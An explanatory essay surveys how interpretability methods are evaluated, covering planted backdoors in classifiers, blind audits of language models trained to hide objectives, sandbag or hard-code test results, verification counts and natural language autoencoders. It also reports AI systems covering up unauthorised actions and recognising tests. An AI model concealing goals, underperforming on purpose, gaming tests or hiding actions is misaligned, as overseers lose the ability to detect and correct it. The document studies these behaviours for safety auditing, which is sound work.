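Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, implanted 12 triggers in a classifier of ImageNet photographs. A trigger, also called a trojan or backdoor, is a feature that makes the model give a particular wrong label. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the model answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles covering the whole picture, such as wood grain. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the model answer "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test images, and the objects on 31% to 43%.

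The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch. Most were little or no better than a simple edge detector at highlighting the patch.

They then tested nine methods of feature synthesis, which don't need examples of the trigger. Most of these methods generate new images that push the model towards a chosen label. A thousand people, in groups of 100, looked at the results and picked the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single method got people above 50%. Nobody could reliably identify the styles with any method. Showing people the images from all nine methods together gave the best average, though not by a statistically significant margin.

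Finding a real fault would be harder. The researchers applied the methods to the label that the trigger produced, whereas an auditor would have 1,000 labels to consider and no list of eight answers to choose from. The survey couldn't measure false alarms because every question had a trigger to find.

### Language models with hidden behaviours

In 2025, Samuel Marks and others trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models and to conceal this objective. Reward models are networks that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model with various auditing tools, and three identified it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that one successful technique was to inspect the active features of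 a sparse autoencoder.

This result is impressive because the teams had to work out the objective for themselves. But it covers only one model, so it gives no general discovery rate and doesn't show how often the same teams would have reported a planted objective in a model without one. Blind audits can also fail. Sheshadri and colleagues note that in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), talking to the models was not enough to identify those trained to underperform on purpose. They add that the same people cannot repeat such an audit once they know the answer.

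They therefore replaced the people with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to audit. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Each model was then trained in one of two ways not to confess. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished with ten guesses.

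| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Runs in which the auditor found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Writing many user messages instead of replies | 53.2% |
| Continuing many replies whose opening the auditor supplies | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second language model to write varied prompts, and none of them looks inside the audited model. Tools that do look inside raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the auditor's average success was about 4 points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

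A run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right, even if the other nine were wrong. The success rates therefore don't account for false alarms, and an inspector who has to act on a single guess should expect to be right less often.

The planting can also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of these models against criteria fixed in advance. Each model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B did. Only 7 passed, so a tool that finds nothing in one of the other 6 has not necessarily failed.

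Two other benchmarks are closer to ordinary classification. In *Pando* (2026), each model answers yes or no from ten named fields according to a planted decision tree, and an auditing agent has to predict its answers on new inputs. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases, such as choosing a lower dose when the patient is Asian, in models that answer multiple-choice medical questions. They audited 163 of these models, and an auditor without access to a model's internals did best on those whose written reasoning mentioned the bias, with a rank correlation of 0.79. All three tools for examining the internals helped with the race bias, but honesty steering lowered the average score on the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

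### Confirming a suspicion or finding something new

These experiments gave the auditor very different amounts of information at the start. Wang and colleagues first showed the auditor ten answers affected by the bias. The people in the trigger survey chose from eight options. The auditor of the 56 language models started with no list of candidates.

Confirming or rejecting one suspected cue takes at most 1 bit of information. Picking the right one of eight equally likely triggers takes 3 bits, and finding a cue that could be any of 1,000 equally likely features takes about 10. An explanation can therefore do well on a test of one suspected cue and still contain far too little information to find a cue among 1,000 features.

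An auditor who already suspects a cue may not need an explanation. She can add the hospital tag to some X-rays and count how many predicted labels change, which is how Adebayo and colleagues checked their models. That count is more reliable than an attribution map that highlights the tag whether or not the model uses it. Explanations are more valuable when they suggest a cue nobody had thought to test.

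One of the 56 language models expresses scepticism about AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. With chat alone, the auditor found this bias in 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model. When it also had sparse autoencoder features, it found the bias in 8. Some of these features concerned AI governance and criticism of government. They didn't identify the bias directly, but they led the auditor to ask about AI policy until the model's answers revealed it.

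The same tool failed on a model that cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. It produced a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". A low discovery rate may therefore mean that the explanation lacked the information or that the reader didn't know how to use it.

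### Is planted reasoning easier to find?

Training that implants a trigger tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the response. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that finding an implanted trigger may be much easier than finding a real fault. Language models provide direct evidence for this concern. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models before and after training on one narrow behaviour. The change in their internal activity revealed the subject of that training even on unrelated text. The paper calls these traces artificially strong compared with those left by ordinary, varied training.

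Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects whether a planted quirk can be found. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small language models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then looked for the quirks with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The figure fell to 16.3% when a different model learned the quirk by imitating one of the 61. It was 10.8% when the researchers added the quirk during a stage of the model's original training, which is probably closer to how a real model would acquire one.

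Mixing unrelated data into the training, a common suggestion for making planted models more realistic, did not reliably help. Of eight comparisons, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

*Pando* argues that failures on planted models still count, because a method that struggles in a favourable, simplified setting is unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing a real model. This is reasonable if planting only makes reasoning easier to find, but planting can also damage a model. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a gentler method, the models' general abilities improved. The more those abilities recovered, the more the logit lens, a tool that translates internal activity into words, tended to improve at finding the planted rule. Some failures on the original models may therefore be due to the damage.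 The relationship isn't consistent, though. Among the medical models, better general performance went with more visible traces of the race bias but less visible traces of the gender bias.

Another reply is to vary the strength of the planted cue, so that a measure has to track weak reliance as well as strong. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained image classifiers with a coloured block in anywhere from 0% to 100% of the training images. None of the three versions of an established concept method reliably tracked how much the classifiers still used real concepts. *HullProbe* (2026) tinted ships' hulls red or blue and counted how many predictions changed when the colour did. This count correlated at −0.97 with accuracy on the groups of images where the shortcut misleads. *HullProbe* concludes only that the measure ranks known reliance correctly, since natural cues are messier than planted ones.

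The most direct response is to study behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had a language model search for odd behaviour in other models and edit the prompts to find what caused it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut this to 1 of 30, so the names had caused most of the errors.

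A second language model then predicted whether particular edits would change a behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders had helped in earlier audits of planted models, but here none of them made the predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk stands out because it adds something to the model's internal activity that isn't in the prompt. The cause of natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already, and the tools seldom show how that cause is connected to the response.

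This is serious evidence that success on planted models may not carry over, though the two kinds of test also involve different tasks. In the earlier audits, someone had to discover a hidden behaviour, while here the predictor was given the behaviour and a possible cause and had to judge whether they were connected. The new test also covers only causes that an edit to the prompt can confirm, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that in those cases anyone with access to the model could make the edit instead of using the tool.

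## Counting the share of mechanisms that have been verified

Nobody planted the mechanisms in an ordinary classifier, so researchers who study one have no answer key. They can still propose mechanisms one at a time, run an experiment that could refute each of them, and keep a running count of the ones that survive:

verified share = verified mechanisms / a stated total

A mechanism may be a single neuron or a circuit. A neuron is a unit that outputs one number (its activation) for each input, and a circuit is a set of units that pass information to one another. The share of verified mechanisms may rise from year to year because people are getting closer to a full explanation of the model, but it can also rise or fall because of what someone chose to count.

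### How the total decides the answer

Suppose a team studying a lender's neural network has proposed 40 mechanisms, such as a group of neurons that checks an applicant's debt. The team has tested 20 of them, and 12 passed. The verified share is 12/20 = 60% of the mechanisms tested, or 12/40 = 30% of those proposed. If a language model then proposes 400 more, the second figure falls to 12/440, or 2.7%, even though the team knows as much about the network as before.

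The 60% may not hold for the 20 untested mechanisms. If the team started with the mechanisms that looked easiest to confirm, the rest will probably do worse. If it had chosen which 20 to test at random, it could estimate that about 24 of the 40 would pass, give or take 6. Neither figure covers mechanisms that nobody has proposed.

The team could instead use the number of neurons as its total, since the network's design fixes that number. Many researchers prefer to study the features of a sparse autoencoder, but whoever trains the autoencoder chooses how many features it has. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as those features, which removes one reason for avoiding neurons.

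The share of neurons kept in an experiment depends on which neurons are counted. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many blocks of neurons, plus one shared block that is always on. They kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks, or 7.8%, and the model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by just 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that this leaves the shared block untouched. With that block included in the total, the same experiment keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping the top 12% produces the same rise in loss.

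A plain count also treats a mechanism behind half of a lender's refusals the same as one that matters for a single applicant. The team can instead weight each mechanism by how much of the behaviour it accounts for. If 3 of the 12 verified mechanisms account for 80% of the lender's decisions, the weighted share is at least 80%, while the plain count is 30%. The 400 new proposals would no longer lower the figure unless they affected decisions.

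Weighting can also mislead, because contributions do not always add up. If failing either the income check or the debt check leads to a refusal, switching off only one of them changes nothing for an applicant who fails both, so neither is counted as contributing to the refusal. Weighting also hides rare mechanisms, such as a postcode rule that affects 1 applicant in 1,000 but may be what an inspector is looking for. It is safest to publish the raw counts (12 passed, 8 failed, 20 untested) with any percentage, so that readers can choose the total that suits their question.

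### What it takes to verify a mechanism

Suppose the team thinks a certain group of neurons checks debt. The simplest test is ablation, which means setting the group's activations to zero or replacing them with their averages. If the claim is right, the network should stop distinguishing high debts from low ones, and its treatment of income should not change. Ablation can miss a real mechanism when another part of the network does the same job. It can also exaggerate a mechanism's importance, since those zeros may never have occurred in training and may make the network behave strangely.

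Swapping activations between inputs reduces this second risk. The team runs the network on an applicant with low debts and on one with high debts, then copies the group's activations from the second run into the first. If the group carries the result of the debt check, the network should now refuse the first applicant. If the team instead copies activations from an applicant with the same debts but a different income, the decision should stay the same.

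Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, applies this idea to a whole explanation at once. The explanation has to state which parts of the network matter and which fact about the input each of them computes. The test then goes as follows:

1. Take an applicant, and for each part that matters, pick another applicant at random who agrees with the first on the fact that the part computes. For the debt group, this can be anyone with the same result on debt, whatever their income or postcode.
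2. Replace the part's activations with those from the applicant picked for it.
3. Replace the activations of every part that the explanation calls irrelevant with those from any random applicant.
4. Repeat this for many applicants and measure the loss.

If the explanation is right, the replacements remove nothing that the network was using, and the loss should hardly change. The score is

share of loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

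Here L_model is the loss of the untouched network, L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements, and L_shuffled is the loss when each applicant gets the network's output for a random other applicant. If these are 0.20, 0.34 and 0.90, the explanation recovers (0.90 − 0.34)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 80% of the loss. The other 20% means that the network uses something that is irrelevant according to the explanation.

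The team still has to decide whether 80% is a pass, and researchers have no agreed standard for this. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a common framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims about mechanisms. For now, two teams that each report ten verified mechanisms may mean different things by "verified".

Testing a long list of proposals also produces false passes. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found activity that appeared to track the people's emotions, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of places it searched. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same problem. Even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks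 that have random weights and have learned nothing. If a false proposal has a 5% chance of passing the lender team's test, 400 false proposals would yield about 20 "verified" mechanisms, more than the 12 the team started with. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives and reporting the uncertainty. When keeping a running count, it helps to start by running the same tests on a network with random weights and reporting how many proposals pass there.

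### From curve detectors to most neurons

Some of the most thorough verification so far concerns a few neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI studied a family of its neurons that each respond to curves at a different orientation. They tested these curve detectors on photographs and artificial drawings, and worked out from the weights how neurons that detect short lines feed into them. In 2021 they used this account to write replacement weights by hand, without any training, and the new neurons responded to curves much as the originals do.

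A hand-built replacement is strong evidence that the account contains everything needed to detect curves. It would not by itself show that the trained neurons work the same way, but the researchers had also read the wiring from the trained weights. The curve detectors are only a handful of the network's thousands of neurons, so even a perfect explanation of them adds very little to the verified share.

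In 2023, Steven Bills, Cammarata and others at OpenAI then automated the work by having GPT-4 describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 saw passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short description, such as "references to films". It then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of other passages. The score was roughly the correlation between predicted and real activations, so 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means a useless one. About 1.7% of the neurons scored above 0.7 when half of the test passages were ones that activated the neuron strongly, but only about 0.2% did when the same descriptions were tested on random passages alone.

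In 2025, Anthropic published attribution graphs, which trace how a language model gets from a prompt to its answer. The researchers replace parts of the model with a stand-in whose features are easier to label, calculate how strongly each feature influences the others, and remove the weakest links. They then check the graph by changing features in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas leading to the answer "Austin". When the researchers swapped in features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

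*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata, who by then worked at the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a much more optimistic figure. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

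Many researchers had given up on single neurons because they seemed to mix unrelated ideas. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that foxes' faces and pointed flames also activate it, and that round shapes suppress it. The new description is better than "cats and cars" because it correctly predicts these other responses.

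Still, someone who looks hard enough can find a common theme in almost any list. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and says several of its examples still look mixed to him. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation one includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages. He offers the number as a rough indication and says he kept it because early reviewers felt lost without one.

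Tigges and colleagues ran stricter tests on descriptions like these, using a different Qwen model. A language model given a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This result is encouraging, but the test is not very demanding. A description that only says "American states" would probably distinguish passages about Colorado from random text, even if the neuron ignores every other state.

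Their second test is closer to causal scrubbing. They switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, then supplied activations that a language model had predicted from the neuron's description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage they estimated was repairable. This is better evidence than the 95% figure, because the description has to be accurate enough for the rest of the network to use the predicted activations. But it covers only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

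A description of when a neuron fires can also miss what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron that makes the word "John" more likely in two unrelated settings, one about who wrote a Gospel and the other about the password cracker John the Ripper. An earlier automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. They also found that neurons made two unrelated contributions to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

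### Why these percentages do not form one series

It is tempting to read the record as progress from 1.7% to 25% to 90%, but each figure is a share of something different.

| Year and model | Share | Of what | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, GPT-2 XL | 1.7% | All neurons | Predicted activations correlate with real ones above 0.7 |
| 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 25% | Prompts the researchers tried | The researchers found the insight satisfying |
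| 2026, GPT-2 XL | About 70% | A random sample of 500 neurons | The neuron has one main meaning |
| 2026, Qwen3-32B | About 90% | Neuron poles | The pole has one main job |

The 2025 figure counts prompts, and a model can answer an unlimited number of them. The other three figures count parts of a model, but the last counts each neuron's two poles separately. A neuron with one job at each pole therefore counts as two successes in that row, but might count as a failure in the rows above it.

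The two figures for GPT-2 XL come closest to a fair comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to that model with modern AI tools and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of its neurons have just one main meaning. With 500 neurons, the sampling error is only about 4 points either way, but the two figures use different standards of success. A neuron can have one main meaning even if nobody can predict its activations with a correlation of 0.7. Some of the increase must come from better tools and some from an easier test, and these figures don't show how much comes from each. Scoring the new descriptions by the 2023 method would separate the two effects.

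The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, welcomes Cammarata's work but makes the same point, that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

None of the four percentages is strictly a share of verified mechanisms. The 2023 score comes from predicting activations without changing anything in the model. "One main job" is a judgement about how many things a neuron does, and a description of that job still has to pass an intervention. Only the attribution graphs involved routine interventions, but their success rate measures how often they gave insight. The 73% from Tigges and colleagues also comes from an intervention, but it measures how much damage the descriptions repair, not how many of them pass.

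### A verified circuit that later split

A count of verified mechanisms can also go down, or become ambiguous, when someone repeats the work. A good example is the circuit for identifying indirect objects, which Kevin Wang and others found in GPT-2 Small in 2022. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to continue with "Mary". Its choice between the two names resembles a classifier's choice between two labels.

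Wang and others identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as mainly responsible for choosing the right name. Some detect that a name occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the last group copies the remaining name to the output. When the researchers replaced the other heads' activations with averages, the circuit kept about 87% of the model's preference for the right name. They also found backup heads, which take over the copying when the heads that normally do it are ablated. By the standards of 2022, this was a verified mechanism, and it became a standard test case for new methods.

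That result was an average over many prompts. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly. They wrote 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary"). For each attention head that mattered, their method removed incoming signals, the most influential first, until the head no longer attended to the word in question. The removed signals became links in the circuit. Then they measured how much any two circuits had in common.

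They found no single circuit for the task in any of the three models they studied. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fall into two clearly separate families, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M, which is similar in size and design, the circuits group mainly by wording. In the larger Gemma-2 2B, neither factor separates the circuits cleanly, and they seem to depend on finer details of the prompt.

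The original claim about the 2022 circuit was roughly right about the average prompt but too broad as an account of how the model handles each one. Some signals recur in both families, and in other places different heads play similar roles. There is no obvious way to record this in a running count. The single verified circuit might be replaced by two narrower ones, or it might no longer count as verified until someone tests each version separately.

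The count also depends on how finely circuits are compared. When Franco and colleagues compared circuits only by which heads they contain or which heads they connect, the families were less distinct. The division was sharpest when they also compared the signal that passes along each connection. A team that counts sets of heads might therefore record one mechanism where a team that counts signals records two. Each entry in a count should include the prompts it covers, the level of detail and the test it passed, so that others can tell a revised mechanism from a refuted one.

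### Does a high share of recovered loss show understanding?

Because counts of mechanisms are unstable, some researchers prefer to report how much of a model's loss an explanation recovers. The loss covers everything the model does on the chosen inputs, and nobody has to decide where one mechanism ends and another begins. If an explanation wrongly calls something irrelevant, scrubbing it usually makes the predictions worse.

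The score depends on which baseline counts as 0%. Suppose a language model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.3 when an explained version of one layer replaces the real layer. If replacing the layer's activations with its activations on random inputs gives a loss of 4.0, the explanation recovers 0.7/1.0 = 70% of the loss. If the baseline instead sets the layer to zero, which breaks the model and raises the loss to 10, the same explanation recovers 6.7/7.0 = 96%. The researcher Leo Gao warned in 2024 that measuring loss recovered against a zeroed layer gives misleadingly high numbers.

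Gao was replying to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024), which objects that equal changes in loss are not equally important, because improvements become harder as a model gets better. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An autoencoder might capture just 50% or 10% of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

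Gao agreed that effective computing power is a better scale. Nanda replied that the right curve for converting loss into computing power is hard to find, and that he usually reports the plain change in loss. He added that researchers did not know how to evaluate these autoencoders. Publishing the three losses would settle part of this dispute, because readers could then calculate whichever score they prefer.

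A perfect score can also be uninformative, as with sufficiency. An explanation that marks as relevant every part of the network and every detail of the input leaves nothing to replace, so it recovers 100% of the loss. The score therefore has to be reported with some measure of the explanation's size, just as a compact proof's bound is reported with the proof's length.

Even a short explanation with a perfect score can be wrong about what the network computes. If high debts and rejected postcodes always occur together in the lender's files, causal scrubbing cannot distinguish neurons that detect high debt from neurons that detect rejected postcodes, because applicants with the same debt result also have the same postcode result. As in prediction experiments, the team would have to add applicants with only one of the two.

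Finally, the loss is an average, so rare behaviour hardly affects it. Nanda worries that people may understand some of what Cammarata's neurons do without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In Hindustan Times's example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. An explanation could omit that combination and still recover 99.9% of the loss on ordinary text.

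A low share of recovered loss is good evidence that an explanation leaves out or misdescribes something important, but a high share is much weaker evidence of understanding. A high share shows that the explanation predicts which parts of the network can be scrambled without much harm on the inputs tested. Whether it shows more than that depends on how short the explanation is and how varied those inputs were.

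### Anthropic's move away from complete explanation

The share of mechanisms that have been verified makes most sense as a measure of progress if the goal is to explain the whole model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had dropped that goal by December 2025, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. Anthropic's team followed a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

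Lindsey gives several reasons for the change:

- *Present needs.* Anthropic needs interpretability now to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will affect its models.
- *Less revealing text.* People can learn less about newer models by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
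- *Investigations.* AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Finding out why often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time.
- *Difficulty.* A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to produce, while translating internal activity into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such translations, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

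Only the last of these reasons concerns whether complete explanation is feasible. The others are about urgency, and they would apply even if we were certain to have a complete explanation in ten years. The decision is therefore weak evidence that complete explanation is impossible.

Separate evidence suggests that the task grows with the model. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 language models need on each token to keep their loss within 2.9% of normal. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The larger model therefore has about 20 times as many active neurons to account for, although the share alone would make it look easier to explain.

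Cammarata is more hopeful about explaining everything. In passages that thezvi quotes, he compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle, where each piece placed limits where the others can go. He thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most, and that larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. If he is right, verification should speed up as more of a network is understood. Repeating the count on one model, with the same list of neurons and the same intervention test, could show whether it does.

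## Checking written explanations used in model audits

It is hard to tell whether an English translation of a model's internal activity is right, even though anyone can read it. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which produces such translations, has had the fullest test so far of whether explanations become more informative as training proceeds. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained these autoencoders for three Claude models and tested their explanations at several points during training.

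The texts describe a language model's internal state while it processes one token. They do not explain a classifier's decision, so their success rates don't apply to explanations of decisions such as a lender's refusals. They are useful here because training produces a running score, which researchers have compared with how true and useful the texts are.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

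When a language model processes a token, its state at any one layer is a list of numbers, 3,584 of them in the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. A natural language autoencoder turns the list into text and back again, using two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives the list where its prompt would normally have a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* sees only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the list. Training repeats three steps:

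1. Run the model under study on ordinary text and record its state at one layer.
2. Have the verbalizer describe the state, and have the reconstructor turn the description back into a list.
3. Reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to close reconstructions, and adjust the reconstructor so that its lists come closer to the originals.

These steps don't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both networks on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a snippet of text and guesses what a language model would be representing internally at the end of it. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's text close to the style of these summaries.

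The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

If the error is 0.15 when reconstructing the state from the text and 0.50 when always guessing the average state, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the preparation and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. But it compares lists of numbers, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the text is true, or that a reader has learned 70% of what the model was doing.

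### Tests with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which the experimenter knows something that the state should contain. In one, the model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square always marks the right answer or always marks a wrong one. Another language model has to work out which from the description alone. In other tests, the answer is a category that the text belongs to or the text's true continuation.

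Scores on all five tests improved during training for all three Claude models, but some of the gains were small. For Opus 4.6, accuracy on the classification test rose only from 83% to 86%, so the verbalizer had most of this ability before the main training began. Opus 4.6 also had the lowest FVE of the three models but the best results on four of the five tests. A higher FVE therefore doesn't show that one model's descriptions are more informative than another's.

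Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) therefore looked for information that a model has picked up but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B for a blog author's age group, the period in which a book was written and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from descriptions of its own states than from the text.

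This is better evidence because the baseline is the text alone, and the descriptions still helped this reader. A better reader needs them less, though, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both had only the text.

Descriptions can also reveal something that is not in the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They used a verbalizer to describe the difference between each model's state and the original model's, which revealed the word for most of the models. As with other planted behaviour, the word may be easier to find than something a model learned in ordinary training.

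Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the descriptions of its state at the end of that line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's state. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

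In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and again added the difference to the model's state. This increased the share of odd answers more than a random change to the state did. But small changes to the prompt alter the model's answers, and the experiment does not seem to work on Anthropic's public interface.

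### What the descriptions added to audits

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the only obvious clue pointing to Russian was the user's mention of vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian before that mention, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, the descriptions kept naming the language the model later used and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples.

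This is probably the best use of an explanation in the audit, because it suggested a cause that the researchers could then confirm without relying on the explanation. In another case, Opus 4.6 answered a sum with 491 even though a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and attribution graphs supported this.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports signs that Claude suspects it is being tested more often than it admits. The descriptions contained such signs on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. A verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every token it examines, so the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the 50 descriptions contained a sign of suspicion. The 26% depends on this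 arbitrary counting rule and isn't the probability that Claude assigns to being tested. In a simulated blackmail scenario, this method found suspicion less often than Claude expressed it openly.

The signs changed as expected when the researchers made the prompts more realistic or pushed the model's state towards or away from the idea of a test. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that a state tracking artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would respond the same way. The objection is fair, because recognising the style of a benchmark problem is not the same as believing that someone is testing you. The results support comparisons between kinds of prompts better than they support claims about what Claude believes.

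Auditors have also used the method on the model that Samuel Marks and others trained to seek high scores from reward models while hiding this aim. Without access to the training data, an AI auditor with natural language autoencoders identified the aim 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for an auditor with only other tools. The auditor with autoencoders didn't find significantly more of the model's odd behaviours, but it was better at connecting them to their common cause.

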